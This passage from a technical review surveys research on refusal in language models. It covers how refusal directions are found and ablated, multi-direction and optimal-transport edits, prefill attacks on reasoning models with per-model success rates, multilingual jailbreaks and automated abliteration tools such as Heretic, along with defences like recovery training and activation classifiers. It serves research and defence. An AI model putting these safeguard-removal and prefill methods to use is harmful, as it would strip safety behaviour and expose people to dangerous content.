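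The cones show that the difference-in-means direction is not unique, but not that each direction controls a separate mechanism, because directions at right angles in one layer can still affect each other in the next. Suppose an activation has a component of 3 along $r$ and 2 along $v$, and a later layer adds the $v$ component to the $r$ component. The $r$ component normally rises to 5, but it stays at 3 if someone removes $v$ first. In practice, Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing a learned direction at right angles to the difference-in-means direction weakened the latter in later layers, and vice versa.

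They therefore set a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if removing either one leaves the activations' alignment with the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions came close to passing, and removing any one of them still stopped some refusals, though each new direction was less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together stopped more refusals, and removing four stopped more than removing the difference-in-means direction did. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers gave no similar improvement. This is the paper's best evidence that refusal involves more than one mechanism.

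One weakness is that the team trained every direction towards the same target replies, which they had generated using the difference-in-means direction. Another is that gradient descent can find directions that change a model's output even though the model seldom uses them. To check this, the team trained adversarial suffixes to suppress one of the independent directions. The suffixes suppressed it, and they got past refusal 36% of the time. So a prompt can suppress that direction, but ordinary refusals may not depend on it.

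### Eleven kinds of refusal

Chat models also decline requests that have nothing to do with safety, such as questions that lack essential details. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate difference-in-means direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six kinds concerned safety, content rules or professional advice. Four concerned requests that were incomplete, unanswerable, beyond the model's abilities or addressed to it as if it were human. The last kind was mistaken refusal of harmless requests.

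The team compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Typical values in Gemma were between 0.4 and 0.6, and some pairs were close to 0. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity near 0, so a value of 0.5 means two directions have much in common but also differ considerably. The safety directions resembled each other more than they resembled the directions for missing information or abilities.

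Adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect on how often a model refused. The test used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. When any direction was added strongly, Gemma refused at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in the wording they produced. One produced responses stressing that the model was not human, another produced short expressions of confusion, and others produced moral judgements or warnings about the law.

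Any two directions will look alike once a model refuses nearly everything, so these figures alone are weak evidence of a common mechanism. At lower strengths, where the results are more informative, Joad and colleagues still report much the same trade-off across directions between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, although the directions unrelated to safety took effect more gradually. The exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which at the strengths reported raised refusal of harmful prompts to only 65% in Llama 3 and left it at 50% in Qwen.

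To explain the similarity, the team used sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large set. They looked for features that were active more often on harmful prompts the models refused than on harmless ones they answered. A small core of these features recurred across the kinds of refusal, while many others belonged to only one or two kinds, such as legal disclaimers. Steering with an average of ten refusal features again made the models refuse both harmful and harmless requests, while random features had a much weaker effect.

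A simplified calculation shows how a shared core would affect ablation. Suppose each of the 11 directions combines the same shared part with a part of its own, all these parts are at right angles, and any two directions have a similarity of 0.5. Each direction then has a similarity of about 0.71 with the shared part, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. Averaging all 11 dilutes the individual parts and raises that similarity to 0.96. Removing one kind's direction would leave half of an activation's shared component, while removing the average would leave about 8%.

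On the same set of harmful prompts, ablating the direction for a single kind of refusal reversed between 14% and 39% of Llama 3's refusals and no more than 14% of Gemma's. Ablating one direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 kinds reversed about 70% of Llama 3's refusals and 81% of Gemma's. Both edits remove one direction, so the choice of prompts used to calculate it can matter more than the number of directions removed.

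The results for the safety direction are harder to interpret. Joad and colleagues write that removing it made safety refusals collapse, but models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the four kinds of request unrelated to safety. On the common pool, however, removing the same direction reversed only 14% of Llama 3's refusals and 2% of Gemma's. The mixed direction's advantage is large enough to take seriously, but the exact percentages seem to depend heavily on the test.

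### How many directions does steering need?

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested whether refusal is one direction in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. They used three statistical methods to extract sets of one, two, three and five directions. They considered a set large enough if using more directions brought little improvement, both in causing refusal by adding them and in preventing it by removing them. The models' replies also had to be coherent.

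In both models, one direction was enough for refusals that came from safety training. All three methods found a direction that worked in Qwen, and two did in Llama. These results are compatible with cones, because a model can have many directions that are each enough alone.

But removing the safety directions had little effect when Wang and colleagues instructed the models to decline every request. The team also calculated directions from refusals and helpful answers to the same harmless questions. Removing five of these directions did not stop Llama from refusing, and it damaged Qwen's text.

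This resembles Arditi and colleagues' finding that edited Llama 2 models still refused most harmful requests when Meta's safety prompt was present. But in the newer study, an instruction to decline only harmful requests did not protect the models. With just two small models and 50 prompts in each condition, the study is too small to establish where the boundary lies, but it does show that a model's refusals can have similar wording and different internal causes.

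### Removing several directions at once

Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, tested whether removing more directions stops more refusals. They ran 4,000 harmful prompts through each model and saved the activations just before the reply. They then fitted a self-organising map, a small grid of points that training spreads over a cloud of data. Each training step picks one activation $x$ at random, finds the nearest grid point and moves that point and its neighbours towards $x$:

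$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\theta\,(x - w)$$

Here $w$ is the position of a grid point, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\theta$ is largest for the nearest point and smaller for points further from it on the grid. Subtracting the average harmless activation from each of the 16 points gave 16 candidate directions. A map with only one point settles near the average of all the harmful activations, so difference-in-means is a special case of this method.

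An automated search then tried up to 512 combinations of two to seven directions and kept the combination that produced the most compliance on separate validation prompts. The table shows the attack success rate in per cent on 159 HarmBench requests. The middle column gives results for a single direction learned with Wollschläger and colleagues' method.

| Model | Difference-in-means | One learned direction | Two to seven directions |
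|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 1.3 | 59.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.1 | 32.1 | 88.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 81.1 | 83.0 | 88.1 |
| Qwen 14B | 74.8 | 45.9 | 91.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 88.1 | 89.3 | 93.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.0 | 76.1 | 96.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.9 | 91.8 | 96.3 |

Removing several directions worked best on every model, but the size of the gain varied. On Qwen2.5 3B, removing one direction worked almost as well. On Gemma 2, the difference-in-means direction did badly, but a better single direction came within five points of the best combination. Only the Llama models had poor results with both single directions and much better results with several. Removing two directions was enough for an 82.4% success rate on Llama 3, but reaching 59.1% on Llama 2 took seven.

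The comparison somewhat favours the combinations, because the search tuned them against a judge's verdicts, while difference-in-means was not tuned this way. The figure of zero for Llama 2 is also doubtful. Arditi and colleagues had reported 22.6% for the same model and benchmark, and Piras and colleagues say in a footnote that they could not reproduce that result.

The best directions were fairly similar to one another rather than at right angles, which suggests that they cover neighbouring parts of one structure. Removing seven of them also reduced the distance between Llama 2's average activations for harmful and harmless requests from 8.82 to 2.18, and the spread among harmful activations from 5.85 to 1.25. The edited model may therefore comply partly because its activations separate different kinds of request less well.

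A different method reshapes the activations instead of deleting directions. Nanfack, Belilovsky and Dohmatob (2026), in *Efficient Refusal Ablation in LLM through Optimal Transport*, point out that difference-in-means ignores covariance, which describes how widely activations spread and which of their numbers rise and fall together. Their method looks for the smallest overall movement that gives harmful activations both the mean and the covariance of harmless ones. If both groups have a normal, bell-shaped distribution, the answer is

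$$T(x) = Ax + b, \qquad b = \nu - A\mu$$

where $\mu$ and $\nu$ are the harmful and harmless means. The matrix $A$ stretches or squeezes the harmful spread into the harmless one. If the spreads already match, $A$ changes nothing and the method simply shifts every activation by the same amount.

For example, suppose that along one dimension harmful activations average 10 with a standard deviation of 4, and harmless ones average 2 with a standard deviation of 1. A plain shift moves a harmful activation of 14 to 6, which is still four standard deviations above the harmless average. The transport map also divides the activation's distance from the harmful average by four, so it lands at 3, one standard deviation above the harmless average.

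The team applied the map at only one or two layers, about halfway through each model. With one layer, the map reached success rates of 75% to 79% on three Llama models. This was 0.4 to 2.2 points better than an earlier transport method that treats each number in the activation separately, so matching how the numbers vary together seems to have added little.

Results on Qwen2.5 were mixed. On the 14-billion-parameter model, the one-layer version did worse than removing a single direction (69.8% against 79.5%), while the two-layer version did better (83.8%). The largest gain was 18.3 points, on the 32-billion-parameter model. The two-layer version made the 7-billion-parameter model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

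Stronger attacks of this kind matter for defence. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *INSEP* that Piras's method partly defeated a safeguard that single-direction ablation had left intact. These attacks are weaker evidence about how a model represents refusal. Richard Young (2026) observes in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* that removing refusal may not require several directions, even if refusal occupies several dimensions. He cites work by Pan and colleagues on Llama 3 8B, which found that one dominant direction governed refusal and smaller ones, such as one for role-play, adjusted it.

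In Young's own experiments, removing a single direction failed on Gemma 4 31B, which still refused as often as the original after a difference-in-means edit. An automated search found no setting that brought refusals on its test prompts below 98%, even when allowed thirty times the intended KL divergence. The same approach did not fail in this way on the older Gemma 2 27B. Young did not test the cause, but a few unusually large activation values might have distorted the averages. In that case, the edit failed because the direction was poorly estimated, not because refusal involves more than one direction.

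### Recognising harm and declining to help

A model could recognise that a request is harmful without refusing it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues separated recognising harm from refusing by including harmful instructions that models answered and harmless ones that they refused.

The researchers examined activations at two positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last template token before the reply. When the model answered a harmful request, its activations at the first position resembled those for other harmful requests, but at the second they resembled those for other requests it answered. The decision to refuse seems to form over the few template tokens in between. The researchers had also noticed that models refuse much less when those tokens are missing.

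Zhao and colleagues calculated a harmfulness direction from the earlier position. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests, just as adding the refusal direction did. To tell the two directions apart, they gave the model a harmless instruction and asked it to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the instruction could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

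The effect of the harmfulness direction is the more informative result of the test. "No" is the right answer for a harmless instruction, but it is also a word used to refuse, so the refusal direction might make it more likely regardless of how the model represents harm. A reader of the team's online summary raised a related objection, that a model that was truly refusing would not answer at all, and the researchers accepted that the refusal direction may mostly produce refusing words.

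The harm signal can persist when a model stops refusing. It barely changed when the team fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests, and it stayed strong for some jailbreak prompts that suppressed the refusal signal. A detector based on the harm signal recognised 75% of the persuasive jailbreak prompts given to Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. These tests covered fine-tuning and jailbreaks, and an abliterated model might behave differently. *HARC* reports that jailbreaks suppress both the harm and refusal directions, so how much of the harm signal remains probably depends on the attack.

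The harmfulness direction may partly detect punctuation rather than harm, if harmful and harmless prompts tend to end differently. Template tokens are the same for every prompt, but the last token of an instruction might be a full stop, a question mark or a word. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) calculated harmfulness directions for 75 training runs and found that the last token explained the readings in 71 of them.

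This could affect Zhao's grouping of activations, though it does not easily explain why adding the direction changes a model's answer about harm. After the 2026 study corrected for the last token, readings still agreed substantially between models trained on the same recipe, at least for one group of recipes. Some real signal probably remains, but future tests should use prompts with matching endings.

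### Refusal in other languages

Most of this research uses English prompts. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) reports that in 2025 a team led by a different Wang translated prompts into 14 languages and found that refusal directions transfer between them. That is good evidence for a shared component, because the words of a refusal differ between languages. Translated harmful requests could still get past the models' refusals. Wang's team attributed this to harmful and harmless prompts being less clearly separated in the activations for languages other than English.

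Ifebi and colleagues extended the work to 18 languages, using 385 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless one of similar structure. On Llama 3.1 8B, plain translation succeeded about 8% of the time on average in English, Spanish, Chinese, German and French. The average was above 70% in languages with less training data, with rates of 97% in Zulu and 100% in Yoruba. These figures overstate how often the model gave useful help, because they count every reply that a judge did not classify as a refusal. A filter removed replies in the wrong language or with broken text, but a fluent answer that misunderstood the question would still count as a success.

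The team then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts by their activations. It worked well for Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, even where the models often complied with harmful prompts. In those cases, the activations contained information about harm but did not extend far enough along the English refusal direction to trigger a refusal. For Yoruba and Zulu, the probe did little better than chance in the late layers, so the models may not have represented the harm at all. A successful probe shows only that the information is present. Testing whether the models use it would require changing that part of the activations and checking whether their responses change.

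## 2025 to 2026: prefill attacks on reasoning models, and training against them

The early prefill studies covered a few small models. By 2026, open-weight models were much larger, and many wrote out long reasoning before answering, which gave them more chances to identify harmful requests. FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, tested whether these changes had made prefilling less effective. In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues reported that prefilling still drew harmful replies from all 50 models in the study, including versions of Llama 3 and Llama 4.

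### 23 strategies against 50 models

The main test used 179 plainly harmful requests, with an emphasis on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For most of the 23 strategies, an abliterated Gemma 3 model wrote five openings for each request, and the team used the same ones on every model. The two judge models did not see the opening, so the attacker's own words could not raise the score. A reply counted as a success only if both judges accepted it.

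The table shows the percentage of requests that produced at least one such reply. The first column of figures is for 115 tries without a prefill, the second for the five openings of the most successful strategy, and the third for all 115 openings. All the models listed except Qwen3-Next Instruct are reasoning models, and for these the opening came at the start of the reasoning. DeepSeek fine-tuned the two Llama models on reasoning generated by its R1 model.

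| Model | No prefill | Best strategy | Any strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 671B | 83.2 | 96.1 | 99.4 |
| Llama 8B, R1 version | 74.3 | 87.7 | 97.8 |
| Llama 70B, R1 version | 63.1 | 91.6 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 7.3 | 87.2 | 97.2 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6 | 32.4 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.6 | 17.3 | 25.1 |

Two other large Chinese models were also vulnerable. The best strategy succeeded on 74% of requests to GLM-4.7 and over 90% of requests to Kimi K2 Thinking, and at least one strategy succeeded on nearly every request.

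Some models often complied without a prefill. DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful reply to 83.2% of the requests when the team asked each one 115 times. Most of the Llama 3 and Llama 4 models also complied often under repeated asking, and prefilling raised the rate above 90% for many of them. The Llama 3 group includes base models, which never had safety training, but the results still contrast with those for Llama 2 chat, which refused almost everything until someone prefilled its reply. Prefilling made the largest difference to models such as Qwen3-Next Instruct, which otherwise refused reliably.

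Within most families, attacks succeeded about as often on large models as on small ones, which suggests that training matters more than the number of parameters. In one Qwen3 family, the success rate rose with size, from 69.8% at 4 billion parameters to 84.4% at 235 billion. Struppek and colleagues suggest that the architecture may be responsible. A simpler possibility is that the larger model may just have written more answers that were detailed enough to satisfy both judges, since the rate rose only from 92.7% to 97.2% by one judge alone and from 99.4% to 100% by the other.

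Requiring both judges to agree changes the results most for the models that look safest. The best strategy against Qwen3-Next Thinking succeeded 87.7% of the time according to one judge and 97.2% according to the other, but only 32.4% of the time when both had to accept the same reply. For gpt-oss-120b, the success rates for any strategy were 40.2% and 84.4% when the judges were counted separately, and 25.1% when both had to agree. Requiring agreement gives a sensible lower bound, but it may make these two models look more robust than they are.

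A manual check found a few errors in both directions, which did not seem to affect the overall trends. The team did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, since that would have required experts in weapons and other sensitive subjects. They expect most of the answers to be largely correct because the same models are usually accurate on harmless questions.

The wording of the opening made a large difference. Averaged over six large models, a generic agreement to help succeeded on 19.6% of requests, while an agreement that named the request succeeded on 47.1%. The best strategy averaged 73.7%. Openings that scrambled the text, for example by reversing it or breaking it up with punctuation, usually failed. In 2023, a simple agreement that restated the request made Vicuna comply about 85% of the time. The two studies used different requests and judges, but newer models seem to resist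 the simplest openings better.

### Prefilling the reasoning or the answer

A reasoning model replies in two stages. It first writes a reasoning trace $z$, which template markers separate from the rest of the reply, and then a final answer $a$. The probability of the whole reply to a request $x$ is

$$P_M(z, a \mid x) = P_M(z \mid x) \times P_M(a \mid x, z)$$

An attacker can prefill the reasoning trace or the answer. If the attacker prefills the trace, the model still writes the rest of the trace and the whole answer, so it can recover in either. If the attacker leaves the trace empty and prefills the answer, the model has no chance to reason about the request before it starts complying.

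When Struppek and colleagues prefilled the trace of DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2 Thinking or a Qwen3 model, nearly all the harmful content appeared in the trace, and the final answer was often a refusal. They counted these replies as successes because the traces were well organised, often with step-by-step instructions or working code. Counting them is right for someone who runs the model at home and can read everything it writes. A company that hosts the model could hide or filter the trace, and the reported success rates would then be too high for its customers.

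The reasoning trace was a weak point even without a prefill. DeepSeek-R1 produced harmful content for 83.2% of requests when it reasoned first, but for 14.0% when the team made it skip the trace. For the R1 version of Llama 70B, the rate fell from 63.1% to 36.3%. DeepSeek's training apparently taught these models to refuse much more in their answers than in their reasoning. Prefilling the answer removed most of that difference. At least one prefill strategy succeeded on 93.9% of requests for DeepSeek-R1 and 95.0% for the Llama model.

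OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, by contrast, usually responded to a prefilled trace by briefly explaining why it could not allow the request and then refusing, so only 25.1% of requests succeeded with any strategy. The rate for the smaller gpt-oss model was 25.7%. But when the team left the trace empty and prefilled the final answer, at least 99% of requests succeeded on both models.

Skipping the reasoning made gpt-oss-120b less capable. It normally solved 96.2% of MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. With an empty trace and a prefilled answer, its score fell by 10 to 54 percentage points, depending on the strategy. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it lost an average of 14.8 points. The two Qwen3-Next models kept most of their accuracy under most strategies. Qwen3-Next Thinking kept reasoning even when the team tried to skip that stage.

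Struppek and colleagues argue that the loss often doesn't matter to an attacker, since many harmful requests call for facts rather than reasoning. This is reasonable for the general questions in their test, but they did not test technically demanding requests, where wrong reasoning would be more likely to make the answer wrong. The loss also weakens their assumption that most of the harmful answers were correct, at least for gpt-oss with its reasoning skipped.

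Prefills tailored to a particular model avoided much of this loss of performance. One succeeded on 92.2% of requests to gpt-oss-120b without skipping the reasoning stage, and lowered the model's mathematics score by only 4.8 points. Against Qwen3-Next Thinking, tailored prefills raised the success rate from 32.4% to 54.8%, and the most effective variant raised it to 83.8%. A model's resistance to a standard list of prefills is therefore a poor guide to its resistance to an attacker who has studied it.

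### Prefilling compared with abliteration

The same study compared the two attacks. The team sent each request five times, without a prefill, to abliterated versions of three models. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

| Model | Best prefill strategy | Any prefill strategy | Abliterated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 32.4 | 75.4 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 87.2 | 97.2 | 91.6 |
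| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning skipped | 92.2 | at least 99 | 98.3 |

Struppek and colleagues conclude that abliteration roughly matches prefilling when an attacker can use every prefilling strategy. But that attacker had 115 tries at each request, compared with five for abliteration. In a fairer comparison, with five tries each, abliteration did better than the best single prefilling strategy on all three models, by a wide margin on Qwen3-Next Thinking.

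The team then compared answer quality by taking the highest-scoring reply from each method for each request and using GPT-5.2 to judge which was clearer, deeper and more complete. The abliterated model's answer was judged better in 85.8% of cases for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. For gpt-oss-120b, the prefilled answer was judged better in 86.9% of cases. Prefilling had an advantage because it had many more candidate replies to choose from, so the Qwen result is more convincing than the gpt-oss one. The gpt-oss result may also partly reflect damage from abliteration, which can reduce a model's general ability. The team calls the comparison preliminary, and it used one abliterated version of each model.

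### A forced format and the refusal direction

Constraining only the format of a reply can also suppress refusal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) measured what happens to the refusal direction when the format is constrained. They used WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They gave each question to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B in two forms: with four options and an instruction to reply with a single letter, and as an open question with no options.

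Llama almost never refused a question in multiple-choice form, even if it refused the open-ended version most of the time. It chose the right letter about as often for these questions as for questions it never refused, so lack of knowledge does not explain the refusals.

To see what had changed inside the model, the team calculated a refusal direction by difference-in-means and measured how closely the activations shortly before the reply aligned with it. The effect was clearest at layer 11 of Llama, where the cosine similarity was about 0.11 to 0.12 for open questions that the model usually refused. For the same questions in multiple-choice form it was about 0.035, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. The difference was much weaker in Qwen, which had refused too few questions for a reliable test.

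The change came from the instruction to answer with a letter, not from the list of options. With only the question and the options, Llama gave a probability of about 0.5 to "I", the first word of nearly all its refusals. Adding the instruction cut this to about 0.05. This drop is weak evidence by itself, because any instruction to write a letter makes every other word less likely. Stronger evidence is that the refusal signal in the activations was also weaker before the model had written anything.

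To find which parts of Llama were responsible, the researchers switched off the ten attention heads that contributed most to the scores of the four letters. The probability of the right letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of "I" rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. This suggests that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but these heads account for only a small part of that competition, since the probability of "I" stayed far below 0.5. In Qwen, switching off the equivalent heads did not bring refusal back.

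This was not a prefill attack, because the models still generated their own first token. *J-Anchor* (2026) tracked the harm and refusal signals through a prefill. Both weakened as the prefill went on. By the end, the refusal signal had fallen to its level for a harmless request, while the harm signal stayed above its own harmless level and remained detectable as the model continued the reply. Zhao and colleagues had earlier found a similar separation between the two signals with some jailbreak prompts. A prefilled model therefore seems to retain some information that the request is harmful, which a defence could use to restart the refusal.

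### Training a model to recover

Shallow safety alignment leaves a model with little practice at refusing once a harmful answer has begun. The most direct remedy is to provide that practice. Qi and colleagues wrote training examples that start with a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$, break off after $k$ tokens and continue with a refusal $r$. They fine-tuned the smallest Llama 2 chat model to minimise

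$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\leq k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

The first term makes the refusal more likely after the broken-off answer. The second keeps the model close to its original replies $y'$ to harmless requests $x'$, so that it does not learn to refuse everything. The team set $\alpha$ to 0.2. In half of the training draws, $k$ was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal. In the rest, it was a random number from 1 to 100. The switch to a refusal is abrupt, sometimes mid-thought, and the result is not coherent prose.

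Training with only 256 harmful examples cut the attack success rate for prefills of 5 to 40 tokens from between 42% and 57% to between 2.8% and 4.5%. Success also fell for attacks that the training had not imitated, from 36.5% to 18.4% for optimised suffixes and from 54.9% to 11.3% for repeated random sampling. The model's replies to ordinary instructions were almost as good as before, beating those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before the training.

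Those prefills were all shorter than the longest harmful passages in the training data. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested much longer ones. They fine-tuned a GPT model to write harmful answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens, used the beginnings of these as prefills, and checked whether the attacked model refused within the next 50 tokens. After a 500-token prefill, an ordinary Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3% of the time. A version with recovery training refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests. Zhang and colleagues see this as an arms race in which deeper training moves the point of failure further into the reply but doesn't remove it.

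A 500-token prefill is more of a stress test than a likely attack, because someone who can supply several paragraphs of a harmful answer already has much of what they wanted. The short openings in the FAR.AI study are a more realistic threat. Recovery training covers openings of that length, but Qi and colleagues did not test it against such a varied list, and a model trained to recover from only a few phrases might fail on others. Brugere and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in their defence by drawing training openers at random from a pool of 86 and testing on different ones.

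Recovery training has a more serious drawback than the original tests showed. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) compared several defences on 50 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Llama 3 8B answered 98% of them before recovery training and 26% afterwards, and its score for multi-turn conversation fell from 6.4 to 3.8 out of 10. The same training did not increase false refusals on Gemma 2 9B, but it barely improved resistance to prompt-based attacks. Qi and colleagues had measured usefulness on ordinary instructions, so their tests would not have detected a model that refused harmless requests because of particular words.

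This defence is in the weights, so it works on a user's own computer, whatever software runs the model. But a user can remove it by changing the weights. Zhang and colleagues found that 50 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instructions cut the recovery-trained model's refusal rate after a 100-token prefill from 90% to 10%, so a developer could remove the protection by accident. A local user can also prefill again after the model refuses, which Struppek and colleagues list as an attack that researchers have yet to study.

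### Training several ways to refuse

Coalson and Hong took a different approach, based on the refusal direction. They call ordinary refusal training fail-open, because suppressing one direction is often enough to make a model comply even if other directions also carry refusal. They aim for a fail-closed model, which would still refuse when part of its refusal mechanism stops working.

Training proceeds in rounds. In each one, the team finds a direction that controls refusal, using the gradient method of Wollschläger and colleagues, and adds it to the directions from earlier rounds. They then remove all of these directions from the activations while training the model to refuse harmful requests:

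$$x' = x - Q_k Q_k^\top x$$

Here $x$ is an activation and the columns of $Q_k$ are orthonormal vectors that span the $k$ directions found so far. With one direction, this is ordinary directional ablation. The model can't use any of these directions to refuse during the round, so it has to learn a new one. On harmless requests, the team leaves the activations alone and penalises the KL divergence from the original model. They ran ten rounds with 5,000 harmful prompts and 4,700 harmless ones.

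The team designed the method for attacks through the user's prompt, but also tested it against prefills of 5 to 25 tokens from an affirmative opening. With the method, the average attack success rate across five models fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. The rate was at most 5.5% on two Gemma 2 models and Qwen2.5 14B, but still between 83.5% and 87.5% on Llama 3 8B, which accounts for about 17 of the 21.7 points in the average.

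The result for Llama 3 is surprising because prompt-based attacks succeeded against it only 0.5% of the time on average, the lowest rate in the study. Extra routes to refusal evidently don't help if the model uses none of them once the reply has begun. The training may explain this, because every refusal in it starts at the first token, so the model never practises switching to a refusal partway through a reply. But that doesn't explain why the Gemma and Qwen models did so well after the same training. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may need explicit training against prefills as well.

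As with recovery training, the protection is in the weights and does not need a cooperative user. The team did not test any reasoning models, which may represent refusal differently, so nobody knows whether the method would protect a reasoning trace.

### Defences that need a cooperative host

*SHALLOWDEFEND*, by Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), uses the strong influence of the first few tokens for defence. A system prompt tells the model to begin every reply by assessing what the user wants, then write a decision to comply or refuse, and only then answer. In reinforcement learning, the model gets a reward of 1 if its decision correctly reflects whether the training conversation is harmful and it also writes a reply, and 0 otherwise. The researchers already know which conversations are harmful, so they don't need a judge model.

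The main purpose is to stop attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages. On five tests of such attacks, the average share of safe replies from Llama 3.1 8B rose from 59.9% to 90.4%. The model also refused 20.4% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, up from 10.0%.

Ma and colleagues also used prefilling to test how much the written decision controls the reply. Forcing a decision to refuse made even an untrained model safe. Forcing a decision to comply made untrained models give harmful answers, but the trained ones still usually replied safely, so the training had affected more than the written decision. The team also forced a decision to refuse and then prefilled the start of a harmful answer. A few tokens of that answer removed most of the untrained models' protection. The trained Llama model's protection lasted longer and weakened gradually, but the trained Qwen3 model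 ended up little better than the untrained one.

That last test was easier for the model than a normal prefill attack, because its decision to refuse was in its context. Someone who controls the template could leave the decision out or delete the system prompt that asks for it. Ma and colleagues designed the method to defend against attackers who control only the user's messages, and they say it does not protect against someone who can write as much of the reply as they like.

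Zhang and colleagues propose a defence called Any-Depth Alignment, which uses the assistant header. Safety training puts refusals directly after this header, so the activations there carry a strong signal about whether to refuse. They found that inserting a new header partway through a reply makes the model re-evaluate the conversation, including the reply so far. The signal was much clearer at the inserted header than at the last word of the reply, and it became clearer as the harmful text got longer.

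In the simpler version, the software pauses at regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, and copies the conversation. It adds a header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software ends the reply with that refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the original reply. This needs no training, but it works only as well as the model's original safety training. With this defence, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had a refusal rate of over 95% after a 500-token prefill, compared with below 25% after only 100 tokens without it.

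The second version reads the activation $x$ at the inserted header and does not generate any text. A linear classifier computes

$$p = \sigma(w^\top x + b)$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability that the reply is harmful, $\sigma$ is the same function as in DPO, and the researchers learn $w$ and $b$ from 30,000 labelled conversations. If $p$ is high, the software stops the reply. On Gemma 2 9B with 500-token prefills, the classifier caught between 99.7% and 100% of harmful replies, while the version that generates text caught between 79% and 94%. It wrongly stopped less than 2% of replies on each of eight harmless benchmarks. A check takes about 25 milliseconds, compared with nearly half a second for a separate filter model reading a reply of 10,000 tokens.

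These detection rates are not directly comparable with the refusal rates for recovery training, because a recovery-trained model has to switch from a harmful reply to a refusal, while the classifier only has to recognise 500 tokens of harmful text. Meta's separate filter Llama Guard 4 caught between 91% and 95% of the same replies. Any-Depth Alignment is best understood as a fast and accurate content filter that uses the model's own activations. But the signal it reads is hard to remove by fine-tuning. The classifier still caught about 90% of harmful prefills after Gemma 2 was fine-tuned on harmful answers, and nearly all of them after Llama 2 was fine-tuned the same way.

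These checks are part of the software that runs the model, so a person who uses their own software can leave them out. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend the method for servers that an operator controls. The defence in *J-Anchor* has the same limit because it also has to run alongside the model. It records the harm and refusal signals before the prefill begins and restores the refusal signal when it fades, which substantially reduced attack success in several model families. A company that offers an open-weight model as a service could use either method, since its customers could not switch it off.

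## 2025 to 2026: automated tools, newer models and the cost of the edit

Abliterating a model means choosing a direction, the layers to edit and the strength of the edit. In 2024 Labonne chose a direction by reading a few replies, and Arditi and colleagues used a short list of rules. Since 2025, programs have made these choices by trying many edits and scoring each one. People with little expertise can now repeat the process for every new model, but the result depends on how well the scores reflect what the edit does.

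### Searching for the edit

The best-known of these programs is Weidmann's Heretic, which came out in 2025. It uses a more flexible version of the weight edit:

$$W' = W - \lambda\,\hat{r}\,\hat{r}^\top W$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the edit. A value of 1 gives ordinary weight orthogonalization, and a smaller value removes only part of the component along $\hat{r}$. The strength can differ between layers. Heretic bases later trials on the results of earlier ones.

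Heretic scores every trial by counting the replies to harmful requests that contain a stock refusal phrase and by measuring the KL divergence between the edited and original models' predictions on harmless requests. Lower is better for both scores, but the two aims conflict. An unedited model has zero divergence but keeps every refusal, while a drastic edit can end the refusals by ruining the model. Suppose edit A leaves 20 refusals in 100 at a divergence of 0.05, edit B leaves 10 at 0.2, and edit C leaves 25 at 0.1. C is worse than A on both scores, so there is no reason to choose it. The choice between A and B depends on how much change to the model a person will accept.

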